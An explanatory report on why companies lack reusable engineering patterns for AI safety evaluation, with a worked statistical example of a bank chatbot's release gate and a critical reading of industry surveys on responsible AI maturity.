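# Why organisations lack engineering patterns for AI safety evaluation

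## What is an engineering pattern for AI safety evaluation?

An engineering pattern is a documented, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, together with the circumstances it suits and its drawbacks. With a pattern for safety evaluation, a team could reuse a test design, pass mark and decision procedure that had already worked for others. Responsible AI is the common name for the policies, processes and technical measures meant to keep an organisation's AI systems safe, fair, lawful and accountable. Most large companies now have a written responsible AI policy, but far fewer have a repeatable technical way to find out whether a given system is safe enough to release to customers. Software engineers have dealt with similar gaps elsewhere by writing down patterns.

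### Safety, testing and evaluation

Safety is only one part of responsible AI. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used Australia's eight AI ethics principles to frame its search for good practice. One of them is "reliability and safety", and the others include fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. A good fairness score is little evidence of safety, because an assistant can treat every customer alike while giving them all dangerous advice.

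Safety evaluation means judging, from test evidence and against stated criteria, whether an AI system is safe enough for a given use. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes safety evaluations as assessments of a model's potential to cause unintended harm or to lead to harm through misuse. A bank's chatbot causes unintended harm if it invents the terms of a loan, and leads to harm through misuse if a fraudster talks it into revealing an account balance. Neither risk ever falls to zero, so a system's safety can be tested only after someone specifies the use and a tolerable level of risk.

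That definition distinguishes testing from evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a standard on the vocabulary, and its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines evaluation as determining whether, or how far, a system meets documented criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic of the system. Interviewing users is another. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) also treats testing as part of evaluation, and uses "testing" only for cases where someone runs the model or system.

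The US Army has assigned testing and evaluation to separate organisations. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide* (2016) describes an arrangement in which the Operational Test Command ran most of the Army's operational tests. The Army Evaluation Center, a separate body under the same parent command, wrote the independent report that decision makers used, which covered whether a system was effective, suitable and survivable. The same distinction applies to a test result such as "300 prompts, no harmful answers". Concluding from that result that a system is safe enough to launch is an evaluation, and it requires deciding how many harmful answers would be too many.

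Two companies that both report "evaluating" their AI may be doing quite different things, because the term has no settled meaning. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, contrasts the evaluation of unpredictable AI behaviour with the pass-or-fail test suites of ordinary software. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) defines testing as acquiring evidence and evaluation as computing a success rate from that evidence. NIST asked for comments on the definitions when it published its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, and that month it still listed its testing standard as a draft outline.

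### Frontier developers and deployers

It also matters whether a team evaluates a model or a system. The model is the trained component, and the system is that model in its application, with its data sources, tools, filters and user interface. In Xia and Zhu's example of a self-parking car, a good score for the model that recognises objects does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

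Different organisations usually hold the two. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A deployer builds AI into its own products or operations, usually with a model that another company made. Banks, insurers, hospitals and retailers are mostly deployers. Some companies, such as Google, are both.

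A frontier developer has to assess what its model could do in anyone's hands, but a deployer only has to assess what one system will do with one set of users. NIST points out that the developer has deep insight into the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements and the setting but has little technical insight into the model.

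The legal vocabulary is different again. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority. A provider is one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that brands its own assistant may therefore be a provider in law, although engineers would call it a deployer of someone else's model.

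### Patterns, from buildings to software

The idea of a pattern comes from architecture. In 1977 Christopher Alexander, Sara Ishikawa and Murray Silverstein published *A Pattern Language*, a collection of 253 patterns for towns, buildings and rooms. Each describes a recurring problem and then the core of a solution, loosely enough that a builder could use it any number of times without producing the same building twice. One recommends giving every room daylight from two sides, on the grounds that people don't use rooms lit from only one side. The builder chooses the size and position of the windows.

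Programmers took up the idea around 1990. Erich Gamma had been recording designs that recurred in object-oriented software (programs built from interacting units called objects) for his doctoral dissertation, and from 1991 he met others doing similar work at a series of workshops. A draft catalogue was circulating by 1993 and grew into the book *Design Patterns*, by Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides. The book gave developers names for designs that many of them had already used but had no short way to discuss.

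Catalogues use different headings, but most patterns have the same basic parts. The context is the situation in which the pattern applies, and the problem is the difficulty that recurs there. The forces are the conflicting considerations that make the problem hard. *The Design Pattern Catalog form*, which reproduces a layout by the programmer James Coplien, gives them their own heading, "forces, or tradeoffs". The solution is the arrangement that balances the forces. The consequences are what a team gains and gives up by adopting the solution, which Lu and colleagues divide into benefits and drawbacks.

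Known uses come last and do the most to distinguish a pattern from a good idea. The Hillside Group's *Gang of Four Template* calls for at least two examples from real systems in different domains. An untried proposal may be excellent, but we can only guess at its consequences.

### From "be safe" to shared infrastructure

Most organisations begin with a principle. A bank that says "Our AI will be safe" has committed to very little. A policy turns the principle into a rule, such as that no customer-facing assistant goes live until the risk department has accepted evidence of its safety. A process assigns the work, so that the product team requests a review, a test team runs the prompts and a risk officer decides. A tool automates part of that work, such as a script that sends the prompts to the assistant and scores the replies.

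Shared infrastructure is the last step. Every team in the bank uses the same store of test sets, scoring service and records, and the release software blocks any version that has not passed. Much of this belongs to MLOps, the practices and tools for deploying, monitoring and updating machine-learning systems in production. Some of the rules may be policy-as-code, meaning rules written in a machine-readable form that software can check automatically.

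Each step can exist without the next. Lu and colleagues observe that principles without practical guidance leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms", and that the checklists and question lists which followed tend to be ad hoc prompts that still leave practitioners to devise their own solutions. A process depends on people finding the time if it has no tools to support it, and nobody has to act on a tool's scores unless a process requires it. Badagi and colleagues argue that a company running several AI systems cannot keep building separate evaluation tools for each project.

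A pattern is the written design that connects the process to the machinery. It includes enough of the reasoning for another team, or another bank, to build its own version on different software.

### A release gate for a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank wants to launch an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans. The underlying model comes from a frontier developer. The bank adds instructions, a search function that fetches passages from its product documents, and a chat window. It wants a release gate, which is a check that the assistant and each new version of it must pass before going live.

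*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that the evaluation will serve and working back through the threats, the capabilities that matter and the threshold. The paper is about dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, but the same order suits a bank. The bank's decision is whether to release this version to all customers. The threats include invented loan terms, disclosure of another customer's data, and help with getting a transfer past the fraud checks. The bank uses these to define a harmful answer precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on most cases.

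The test team draws 300 prompts at random from the kinds of questions customers ask, runs them through the whole assistant and has reviewers read every answer. The reviewers find nothing harmful.

A system that shows no failures in 300 prompts may still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The largest p reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%, so the bank solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives a p of about 3/300, or 1%, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

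The table is based on 100,000 conversations a day at the bank, each counted as one trial. At that volume, a 1% upper bound on the failure rate still allows an average of up to 1,000 failures a day.

| Test prompts, none harmful | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Harmful conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

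These are upper bounds, so the assistant may fail much less often. But the small test also often misses a poor assistant. An assistant that fails in 0.1% of conversations, or 100 times a day, would pass all 300 prompts about 74% of the time. One that fails in 0.5% of conversations, or 500 times a day, would still pass about 22% of the time.

All of this depends on the sample. Thirty questions, each reworded ten ways, carry much less information than 300 separate questions. NIST says that probabilistic findings need samples that allow generalisation, and real test sets often fall short. Prompts from red teaming, in which people attack or provoke a system to find its failures, are deliberately unrepresentative. The bank should use them, but it cannot count them towards the n in 3/n.

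One harmful answer in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. After correcting that answer, the team needs to test the assistant on new prompts. A clean second run on the same 300 would prove little, because the developers would already have adjusted the assistant to them.

### Turning the test into a pattern

So far the bank has only one test, and another team could learn little from it except a number. With six additions, other teams can reuse the test.

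The first is a threshold that the bank fixes in advance. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds agreed at the design stage and "not debated during evaluation", when a launch date is near and people already know the score. EU law has a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", although a simple question-answering assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and the amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk obligations. The threshold should depend on the severity of the harm. A bank might accept 100 wrong branch opening times a day but not 100 disclosures of customer data, so it would need a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

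The test set needs a version number and an owner. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score in June than in March reflects a better assistant or easier questions. Badagi and colleagues argue that evaluation data need the same upkeep as production code. For the bank, that means adding questions when it launches a product and retiring prompts the developers have seen too often.

Some releases will go ahead despite a failed test, for instance because the version already in use has a worse fault. The rules for the gate should therefore specify who may waive it, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. American defence procurement has a similar procedure. According to the Defense Acquisition University, when a programme seeks a waiver from live-fire testing of a complete weapon system, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who reports to the Secretary of Defense,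 approves the alternative test strategy.

The bank also records each decision, including the versions of the assistant and the test set, the result, who made the decision and the reason for any waiver. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, a failed check immediately creates an exception record and an obligation to fix the fault. A recorded waiver with a repair date is a much smaller concession than an informal, unrecorded one.

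The bank must repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the document search changes. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider can update a model without notice and so change an application's behaviour even when the application's own code has not changed. They therefore consider a gate that runs once before launch insufficient and want evaluation to continue in production.

The last addition is rollback, a tested way of returning to the previous version if a test fails after launch. If the model's supplier has withdrawn the old model, the bank can't roll back unless its engineers built the assistant so that they could substitute another. In that respect, rollback is an architectural requirement, which means it shapes the system's basic structure and is hard to add later.

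A catalogue entry for this gate would also have to describe the forces and consequences. At two minutes an answer, a reviewer would need 100 hours to read 3,000 answers. Automatic scoring is cheaper but introduces its own errors. Requiring 3,000 answers with no failures would also block an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, about 78% of the time. Allowing up to four failures in 10,000 answers keeps the bound under 0.1% and passes that assistant about 44% of the time, but reviewers would have to read more than three times as many answers. The "known uses" section would be blank because the bank is invented. A real entry would need at least two organisations that had run such a gate and could report what resources it took and what it caught.

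## What do surveys of companies show, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of the evidence on how many real companies have anything like the bank's release gate comes from questionnaires that managers fill in about their own employers. Consultancies run most of these surveys, sometimes with a university. Most of the results confirm the gap between written policies and technical practice, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how each survey awards points. No headline score separates safety evaluation from the rest of responsible AI.

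### Policies have become common

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the business journal MIT Sloan Management Review have surveyed managers about responsible AI since 2022. In their 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents in 70 countries, 85% said their organisation was implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022. Nearly a third of the programmes had existed for less than a year, and another 40% for between one and three years.

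McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) found a similar spread of policies among about 500 organisations surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) worked with McKinsey on the survey, and the institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy at 11%, down from 24% a year earlier.

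That 11% comes from a question about the effects of such policies. Respondents could tick effects such as faster time to market or greater customer trust, or tick that they had not implemented any policies. The percentages leave out anyone who ticked nothing. The earlier wave had roughly 750 respondents and the later one roughly 500, so the sampling error on the 13-point fall is about four points either way, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the two waves had different samples, and neither included China.

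Smaller organisations may be less advanced. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* gives the results of an online self-assessment that nearly 250 Australian organisations completed. Fifth Quadrant, a research firm, built the tool for the 2025 edition of its Responsible AI Index, which the government-backed National AI Centre sponsored. The most common practice, reported by 53%, was engaging business leaders on responsible AI, and 45% had set up an AI risk or governance committee.

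### Technical measures in full use

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest gap between policy and practice. In February and March 2024, Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture surveyed 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million and scored them from 0 to 100 on two scales. Organisational maturity reflects how developed a company's governance, roles and processes are, and operational maturity reflects how many technical risk measures it has put into full use. The top level on both scales begins at 87.5. Nine per cent of organisations reached it for organisational maturity and 0.8% for operational maturity. The answers are almost three years old, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of companies today.

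The two scales award points differently. For most governance questions, respondents chose one of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. For technical measures, they also chose one of five answers, but only the highest earned points.

| State of a technical measure | Points awarded | Points if graded like governance |
|---|---|---|
| Not applied | 0 | 0 |
| Under assessment | 0 | 25 |
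| Used ad hoc | 0 | 50 |
| Being rolled out to all relevant systems | 0 | 75 |
| Required for all relevant systems | 100 | 100 |

A company that is still rolling out a framework for managing AI risk gets 75 points for it, but it gets none for red teaming that it is still rolling out. A company that has put half of its relevant measures into full use and is rolling out the other half therefore scores 50. If each measure still being rolled out got 75 points, the company would score 87.5, just enough for the top level. A company can reach that level on the governance scale with four answers worth 100 points and four worth 75.

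The scoring does not always favour governance. A company with a fully working governance model earns only 75 points, because Reuel and colleagues reserved 100 for companies that also extend the model to their suppliers and partners.

The difference in scoring could account for the whole gap between the two averages. The mean operational score was around 35. The regression results imply a mean organisational score of about 70, since the fitted line starts at 69.1 and rises by 0.19 points for each type of AI risk that a company considers relevant, and companies named four or five on average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an operational mean of 35 implies that the average company had about 35% of its relevant measures in full use. Graded scoring would raise that mean to 70 if the other 65% of measures averaged about 54 points (35 + 0.65 × 54 ≈ 70), slightly more than the 50 points for ad hoc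 use.

The low operational score is still informative. A team that does some red teaming for one product because one engineer thought of it has no repeatable method to pass on to the next team. An all-or-nothing score is a reasonable way to count the measures a company requires everywhere, which the executives reported were about a third of the relevant ones.

It is much harder to say how many of those measures were safety tests. The questionnaire covered red teaming, tests for potential misuse, and test cases for a wide range of scenarios. It also covered multi-factor authentication, carbon impact statements and terms of service, and the operational score averages all the measures that apply to a company. Release gates and some testing count towards the governance score instead. To earn 75 points for its risk mitigation process, a company needed "clear stage gates, testing/evaluation procedures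 and multi-disciplinary reviews".

The list of measures also varied between companies, because respondents answered only about risks they had said were relevant. A company could score 100 by recognising one risk and dealing with it thoroughly, while a company that recognised eight had many more measures to complete. Each additional risk was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower, so the scoring slightly penalised companies that recognised more risks.

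The top operational level is also very small, with only eight organisations, or 0.8% of the sample of 1,000. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Reuel and colleagues stress that no organisation reached the top level on both scales. But with eight organisations at the top of one scale and about 90 at the top of the other, there would be a 47% chance of no overlap even if the two scores were unrelated. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that excelling at both is unusually difficult.

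The Australian figures don't have the same scoring problem, because Fifth Quadrant reports the share of organisations that had adopted each practice, for both governance and technical controls. While 53% had engaged their leaders, 20% ran robust processes to detect unintended consequences, emerging risks and model drift in live systems. Another 34% planned to monitor for drift, which is the gradual decline of a model's performance as the conditions it works in change. Only 17% had oversight measures suited to AI systems that learn or act autonomously, and 21% gave members of the public a means of redress if a system harmed them.

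With 250 respondents, sampling error is about five or six points on each of these figures, so it cannot explain a 33-point gap. The wording may explain some of it, because "robust processes" is a more demanding description than "engaging business leadership", which could mean a single presentation to the board. This is still probably the best survey evidence that companies have developed governance further than technical control, though it covers one country and mostly describes monitoring after launch.

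BCG addresses testing most directly, though it is the least precise about it. It reports that companies have concentrated on policies and training, and that testing and evaluation are "often underdeveloped—or not developed at all", but gives no percentage for this. It does say that 30% of companies were building a deeper and more technically rigorous programme, even if this delayed its spread through the company. Nearly a quarter were instead rolling out basic elements quickly.

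McKinsey's respondents said which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. For inaccuracy, the shares were 74% and 71%. For autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, Stanford HAI gives 44% and 29%. Mitigation is a broad term, and a company could have reported it because employees check the system's answers by hand. When respondents chose obstacles to using AI agents at full scale, 36% selected gaps in the tools and controls for responsible AI, and 62% selected security and risk concerns.

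The survey results conflict on whether companies lack the necessary skills. In the later McKinsey wave, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51%. But in the Stanford and Accenture survey, only about 20% said they had too few people skilled in technical risk mitigation. The difference could come from how the questions were asked. McKinsey gave respondents a list of obstacles, which makes it easy to tick several, while Reuel and colleagues asked executives whether their own talent was sufficient. About 80% did not call it insufficient, even though the average company in that survey had about a third of its relevant measures in full use.

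### Is the number of mature companies growing?

The BCG surveys appear to offer a trend, because they give a share of advanced companies for three different years.

| Survey year | Respondents | BCG's description of the advanced group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,093 | Leaders | 16% |
| 2023 | 1,240 | Leaders | 29% |
| 2025 | 1,221 | Fully mature frameworks | 25% |

In its account of the 2025 results, BCG describes the 25% as a slight increase on the 16% of 2022, but leaves out the 29% it announced in 2023. If all three figures used the same definition, the share of mature companies would have fallen by four points from 2023, during the early boom in generative AI, to 2025. That fall would be slightly too large to dismiss as chance, since its sampling error is about 3.5 points.

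The problem is the definition of Leaders. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022) defines them as the most mature of three groups found in the survey answers by a statistical procedure called k-means clustering. The researchers grouped companies by the scale of their efforts (how widely they applied them) and their scope (how many elements and topics the efforts covered). The procedure assigns each company to the nearest of three provisional centres, moves each centre to the average position of its companies, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

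This kind of clustering groups companies by how their scores compare with the rest of the sample, not by a fixed pass mark. If a company scores 60 out of 100 and most others in the sample score around 10 or 30, it joins the top group. If companies in the next sample score around 30, 60 and 90, the same company falls in the middle group, although it has not changed. The percentage of Leaders can therefore fall even if every company improves.

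One input was also a matter of opinion. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a version of the method that used three questions, one of which asked which considerations the respondent personally regarded as part of responsible AI. A manager's broad view of the subject could therefore help the company to be classed as a Leader.

According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the samples differed from 2022 because different individuals took part. BCG does not define "fully mature" for 2025. The three figures therefore do not support either the slight increase BCG reports or a recent fall.

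The 2022 survey alone gives several figures for the share of companies with a complete programme. BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research Highlights the Gap* (2022) says that 25% had comprehensive programmes, a group distinct from the 16% it calls Leaders. VentureBeat's *Responsible AI is a top management concern* applies the 25% to a smaller group. It reports that 84% of respondents thought responsible AI should be a top priority, 56% of those said that it was one, and 25% of those had a fully mature programme, which is about 12% of all respondents. Two other BCG figures give a similar result. BCG found that 52% of companies had a programme and that 79% of those programmes were limited in scale and scope, which leaves 11% of companies with a programme that wasn't. The 25% reported for 2025 is either no change since 2022 or more than double, depending on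 which 2022 figure is used.

McKinsey's trend is slightly more reliable. Its average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a scale that ends at 4. McKinsey dates the two survey waves 2025 and 2026, while Stanford HAI dates them 2024 and 2025. At level 2 a company is integrating responsible AI practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier wave, which had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries and scored them on four dimensions. McKinsey added a fifth dimension, on the governance of AI agents, for the later wave.

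The change of sample could have caused the rise, but the added dimension probably did not, because companies scored relatively poorly on it and it would have pulled the average down. The regional scores are also hard to reconcile, because McKinsey gave the United States 2.4 in the earlier wave, while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for that wave and 2.2 for the later one. Unless the rest of the continent scored far lower, the two organisations must have grouped or weighted the answers differently. An increase of 0.3 points is plausible given the spread of policies, but these data cannot establish it with much precision.

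### Counting incidents

Incident figures might offer a check on the maturity scores, because a company with poor safety evaluation should eventually have more accidents. In both waves of the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among those, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI presents as an increase in the number of incidents.

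The underlying group is small, at about 40 organisations (8% of about 500). The exact number can be inferred from the published percentages, because 38 is the only total near 40 for which every percentage corresponds to a whole number of organisations. For the earlier wave, 8% of 750 is 60, and the total that fits is 64. The same totals also fit the published ratings of how well the organisations handled their incidents. The counts below are inferred in this way.

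| Incidents reported | Earlier wave | Inferred organisations | Later wave | Inferred organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 27 | 29% | 11 |
| 3–5 | 30% | 19 | 50% | 19 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 8 | 13% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| Unknown | 5% | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 64 | | 38 |

If these counts are right, 19 organisations reported three to five incidents in each wave. The share rose because fewer organisations in the smaller later sample reported one or two incidents.

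The margin of error for a share of 50% among 38 organisations is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 38), or about 16 percentage points either way. For the earlier 30% it is about 11 points. The margin on the 20-point increase is about 19 points, so the true change could be from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. Chance is more likely to have contributed because this answer category had the largest rise.

There is somewhat better evidence that the affected organisations became less satisfied with their response. The share rating it excellent or good fell from 67% (43 of 64 organisations) to 42% (16 of 38), a drop of 25 points with a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

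BCG's surveys found failures to be far more common. In 2022, BCG reported that nearly a quarter of respondents knew of an AI failure in their organisation. In 2023, it reported rates of 32% and 38% for two groups of companies. Much of the difference from McKinsey's 8% must come from how the surveys defined the problem. BCG counted anything from a lapse in technical performance to an outcome that put people at risk. McKinsey used a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which requires actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. If the bank's assistant invented a loan term and an employee caught the mistake, it would count as a failure in BCG's survey but probably not as an incident in McKinsey's.

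Neither rate is a good measure of safety, since companies can report only the failures they notice. A company that starts to monitor its systems properly may report more incidents. In the later McKinsey survey, 5% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had experienced an incident.

### Who should deal with the risks of a bought-in model?

Most of these companies are deployers, and many of their executives appear to expect the model's developer to deal with its risks. Reuel and colleagues report that 88% of organisations assigned responsibility for mitigating generative AI risks to the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build applications on. Companies that acted on that view would have little reason to build their own release gate.

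The 88% is the share of respondents who agreed that companies developing foundation models "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks", rather than the organisations using them. The words "will be" make this partly a prediction about law or contracts. Respondents rated this single statement on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and were not asked to divide responsibility between developers and the organisations using the models. People tend to agree with statements presented in this format.

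72% agreed with another statement in the same list, that employees and end-users would play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks such as false answers and data breaches. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 60% agreed with both statements, so many executives evidently did not take "all associated risks" literally. The 88% is decent evidence that executives expect developers to carry the main burden, but it does not show that deployers have stopped checking the models they buy.

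BCG's 2023 survey comes closer to measuring what companies actually do. Of the organisations surveyed, 78% relied heavily on AI from other companies, and 53% used no other AI. A fifth of those using third-party tools did not evaluate the tools' risks at all.

However, the survey counted many activities as evaluation, including internal product reviews, contract clauses requiring the supplier to follow responsible AI principles, and advance certification of the supplier. A company could therefore count as evaluating a tool without sending it any test prompts. Organisations that used seven methods were about twice as likely to uncover lapses as those that used three (51% against 24%). Using more methods may well uncover more problems, but a company that has already had problems also has a reason to adopt more methods.

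### Why McKinsey puts technology ahead of governance

BCG, Fifth Quadrant, and Reuel and colleagues all find governance ahead of technical practice, but McKinsey concludes the opposite. Only about 30% of its respondents reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance and the control of AI agents, and it infers that technical and risk management capabilities are advancing faster than oversight.

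Much of the conflict comes from where each survey places risk management. McKinsey groups it with technology. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, Reuel and colleagues count the risk management framework and the processes for identifying and mitigating risks as parts of organisational maturity. A company with a thorough risk framework and few automated tests would therefore look strong on technology in McKinsey's survey and on organisational maturity in the Stanford and Accenture survey.

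McKinsey's technical dimension, "data and technology", also includes practices that have little to do with testing an AI system. McKinsey associates a score of about 2 with practices such as data quality guidelines and incident response plans. Banks and telecommunications companies had reasons to manage their data long before they adopted chatbots. Good data management is useful for safety evaluation, but a company can have it without having defined what counts as a harmful answer.

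The scoring differs too. McKinsey places companies on graded levels in every dimension, so a partly finished technical programme earns partial credit, whereas it would earn none under the Stanford and Accenture rules. Timing may also have contributed, because the 2024 survey predates most companies' use of AI agents (software that takes actions by itself). By the winter of 2025–26 McKinsey was asking about controls for agents, and even companies with a well-established AI committee might have had no rules for them.

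These explanations make the findings compatible. A company may manage data better than it runs committees, and run committees better than it tests AI systems. McKinsey's published results do not report the testing of AI systems separately, so they give no reason to doubt BCG's judgement that testing is often underdeveloped. But the other surveys do not justify a general claim that companies are good at governance and bad at technology. Settling the matter would require asking the same companies the same graded questions about governance and technology, with a separate score for safety evaluation.

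### Executives assessing their own companies

All these figures depend on what people said about their own organisations, and BCG has some evidence that such statements can be too favourable. An earlier BCG survey, announced in March 2021, reported that 55% of organisations had overestimated the maturity of their responsible AI programmes, although nobody inspected the programmes.

BCG asked managers at 1,034 large organisations to choose one of four descriptions of their overall progress, from none at all to full implementation. The same people then answered 21 detailed questions on subjects such as fairness, safety and accountability, which BCG used to sort the organisations into four stages. BCG counted an organisation as overestimating its progress if its overall rating was higher than its stage. The 55% therefore measures how often one person's two sets of answers disagreed in this way.

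Of all respondents, 35% claimed full implementation, but BCG judged that 54% of this group had overestimated. The claim therefore matched the detailed answers for about 16% of the whole sample. BCG placed 21% of organisations in the top stage, so if it treated that stage as equivalent to full implementation, about 5% had rated themselves too low. The results are good grounds for distrusting broad questions such as "how mature is your programme?". The comparison does not show whether the detailed answers were true, and they may have been too generous as well.

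The Australian self-assessment also suggests that organisations overstate their progress, although Fifth Quadrant reads it differently. Organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average and scored 44 out of 100 on the detailed questions. Fifth Quadrant considers these results close enough to conclude that organisations are not overstating their progress. If the scales are comparable at all, rating themselves at the equivalent of 59 out of 100 is a fairly large overstatement. Fifth Quadrant also finds it reassuring that the Index's main survey produced an average of 43 with the same scoring. The similar averages suggest that the questions give repeatable results, but they don't show that the answers are accurate, because respondents in both samples could have exaggerated to the same degree.

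Senior respondents may also not know the answers to the survey's questions. Reuel and colleagues sought respondents from top management and accepted board members, chief executives and chief legal officers as well as technology chiefs and directors of AI engineering. They asked whether the respondent's organisation required measures such as red teaming and confidence scoring for all relevant systems. A chief legal officer might wrongly assume that a written rule is being followed everywhere, which would make the scores too high, or might not know about a good test suite that one engineering team maintains, which would make them too low.

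The definition given to respondents was not much help, because an executive could sincerely claim to meet it without any test evidence. The conference version of *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questionnaire described responsible AI as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention to empower employees and businesses", and with a fair and positive effect on customers and society.

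The samples lean towards companies already interested in the subject. Fifth Quadrant's respondents chose to complete an assessment to get a tailored report. The Stanford and Accenture survey recruited through LinkedIn and partnerships, among other channels, and rewarded people for taking part. It excluded respondents with no insight into decisions on responsible AI, and organisations that neither saw AI risks nor expected regulation. The margins of error given above assume random samples, so they understate the uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues warn of self-selection, of people giving answers that make them look good, and of a sample that may not represent large companies. They tried to limit these effects with anonymity, indirect questions and checks for suspiciously uniform answers.

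A larger sample would not remove the difficulty. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO have collected data on 2,972 companies, about three times as many as the Stanford and Accenture survey covered. But companies take part voluntarily, and Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* describes the initiative's purpose as benchmarking responsible AI governance, the area companies already report on most readily.

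The consultancies have a commercial interest in their findings. After reporting weak testing, BCG recommends its own products, GenAI Evaluator and the open-source toolkit ARTKIT. Four of the Stanford and Accenture paper's seven authors worked for Accenture, which has used the same survey to advise businesses. Accenture's *Responsible AI* says AI-related revenue would rise by 18% on average for a company that became a "pioneer" in the field, but this is the respondents' own estimate, and Accenture says no company had yet become a pioneer. Accenture also left companies with no responsible AI initiatives out of its maturity framework, which must raise the average level of maturity.

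McKinsey likewise reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI had higher maturity and were far more likely to see AI raise their profits substantially. It calls this investment "a key enabler of sustained value creation". Company size could explain part of the association. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend that much, and very large companies also have more staff, data and uses for AI.

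A consultancy benefits when clients believe they are behind, while executives answering a survey want to seem ahead, and there is no reason to think these biases cancel out. The consultancy's interest is most likely to affect its choice of headline, as with the 29% missing from BCG's comparison. Respondents had reasons to rate their organisations generously, so low figures for specific controls, such as the 20% of Australian organisations with robust monitoring, are harder to dismiss than high figures for policies.

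None of these surveys required companies to produce test results or records of releases they had blocked. Interviews with engineers and product managers cover far fewer companies, but those people are more likely than board members to know what happened before the last launch.

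## Why do product teams struggle to make safety evaluation routine?

Since 2019, people who build AI products have repeatedly told researchers that testing takes time they need to meet the launch date, that few colleagues know how to do it, and that engineers can't work out what to measure from the company's principles. They also report progress, most of it since 2023 and much of it in testing for fairness.

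In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025, all involving people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They then read each study, noted its methods and findings, and grouped the notes into themes.

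Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, the workshops usually with about a dozen people. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore consists mostly of practitioners' own accounts of their work.

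Those practitioners are mostly Western. About 80% of the papers (130) include participants from the United States, 62 include people from the UK or Europe, and nine include people from Asia. Elsewhere in the review, Deng and colleagues put the US share at 38.42% without explaining the difference, though the US is the largest group by either figure. All the reviewers have published papers of the kind they reviewed, so they are partly summarising their own field's conclusions.

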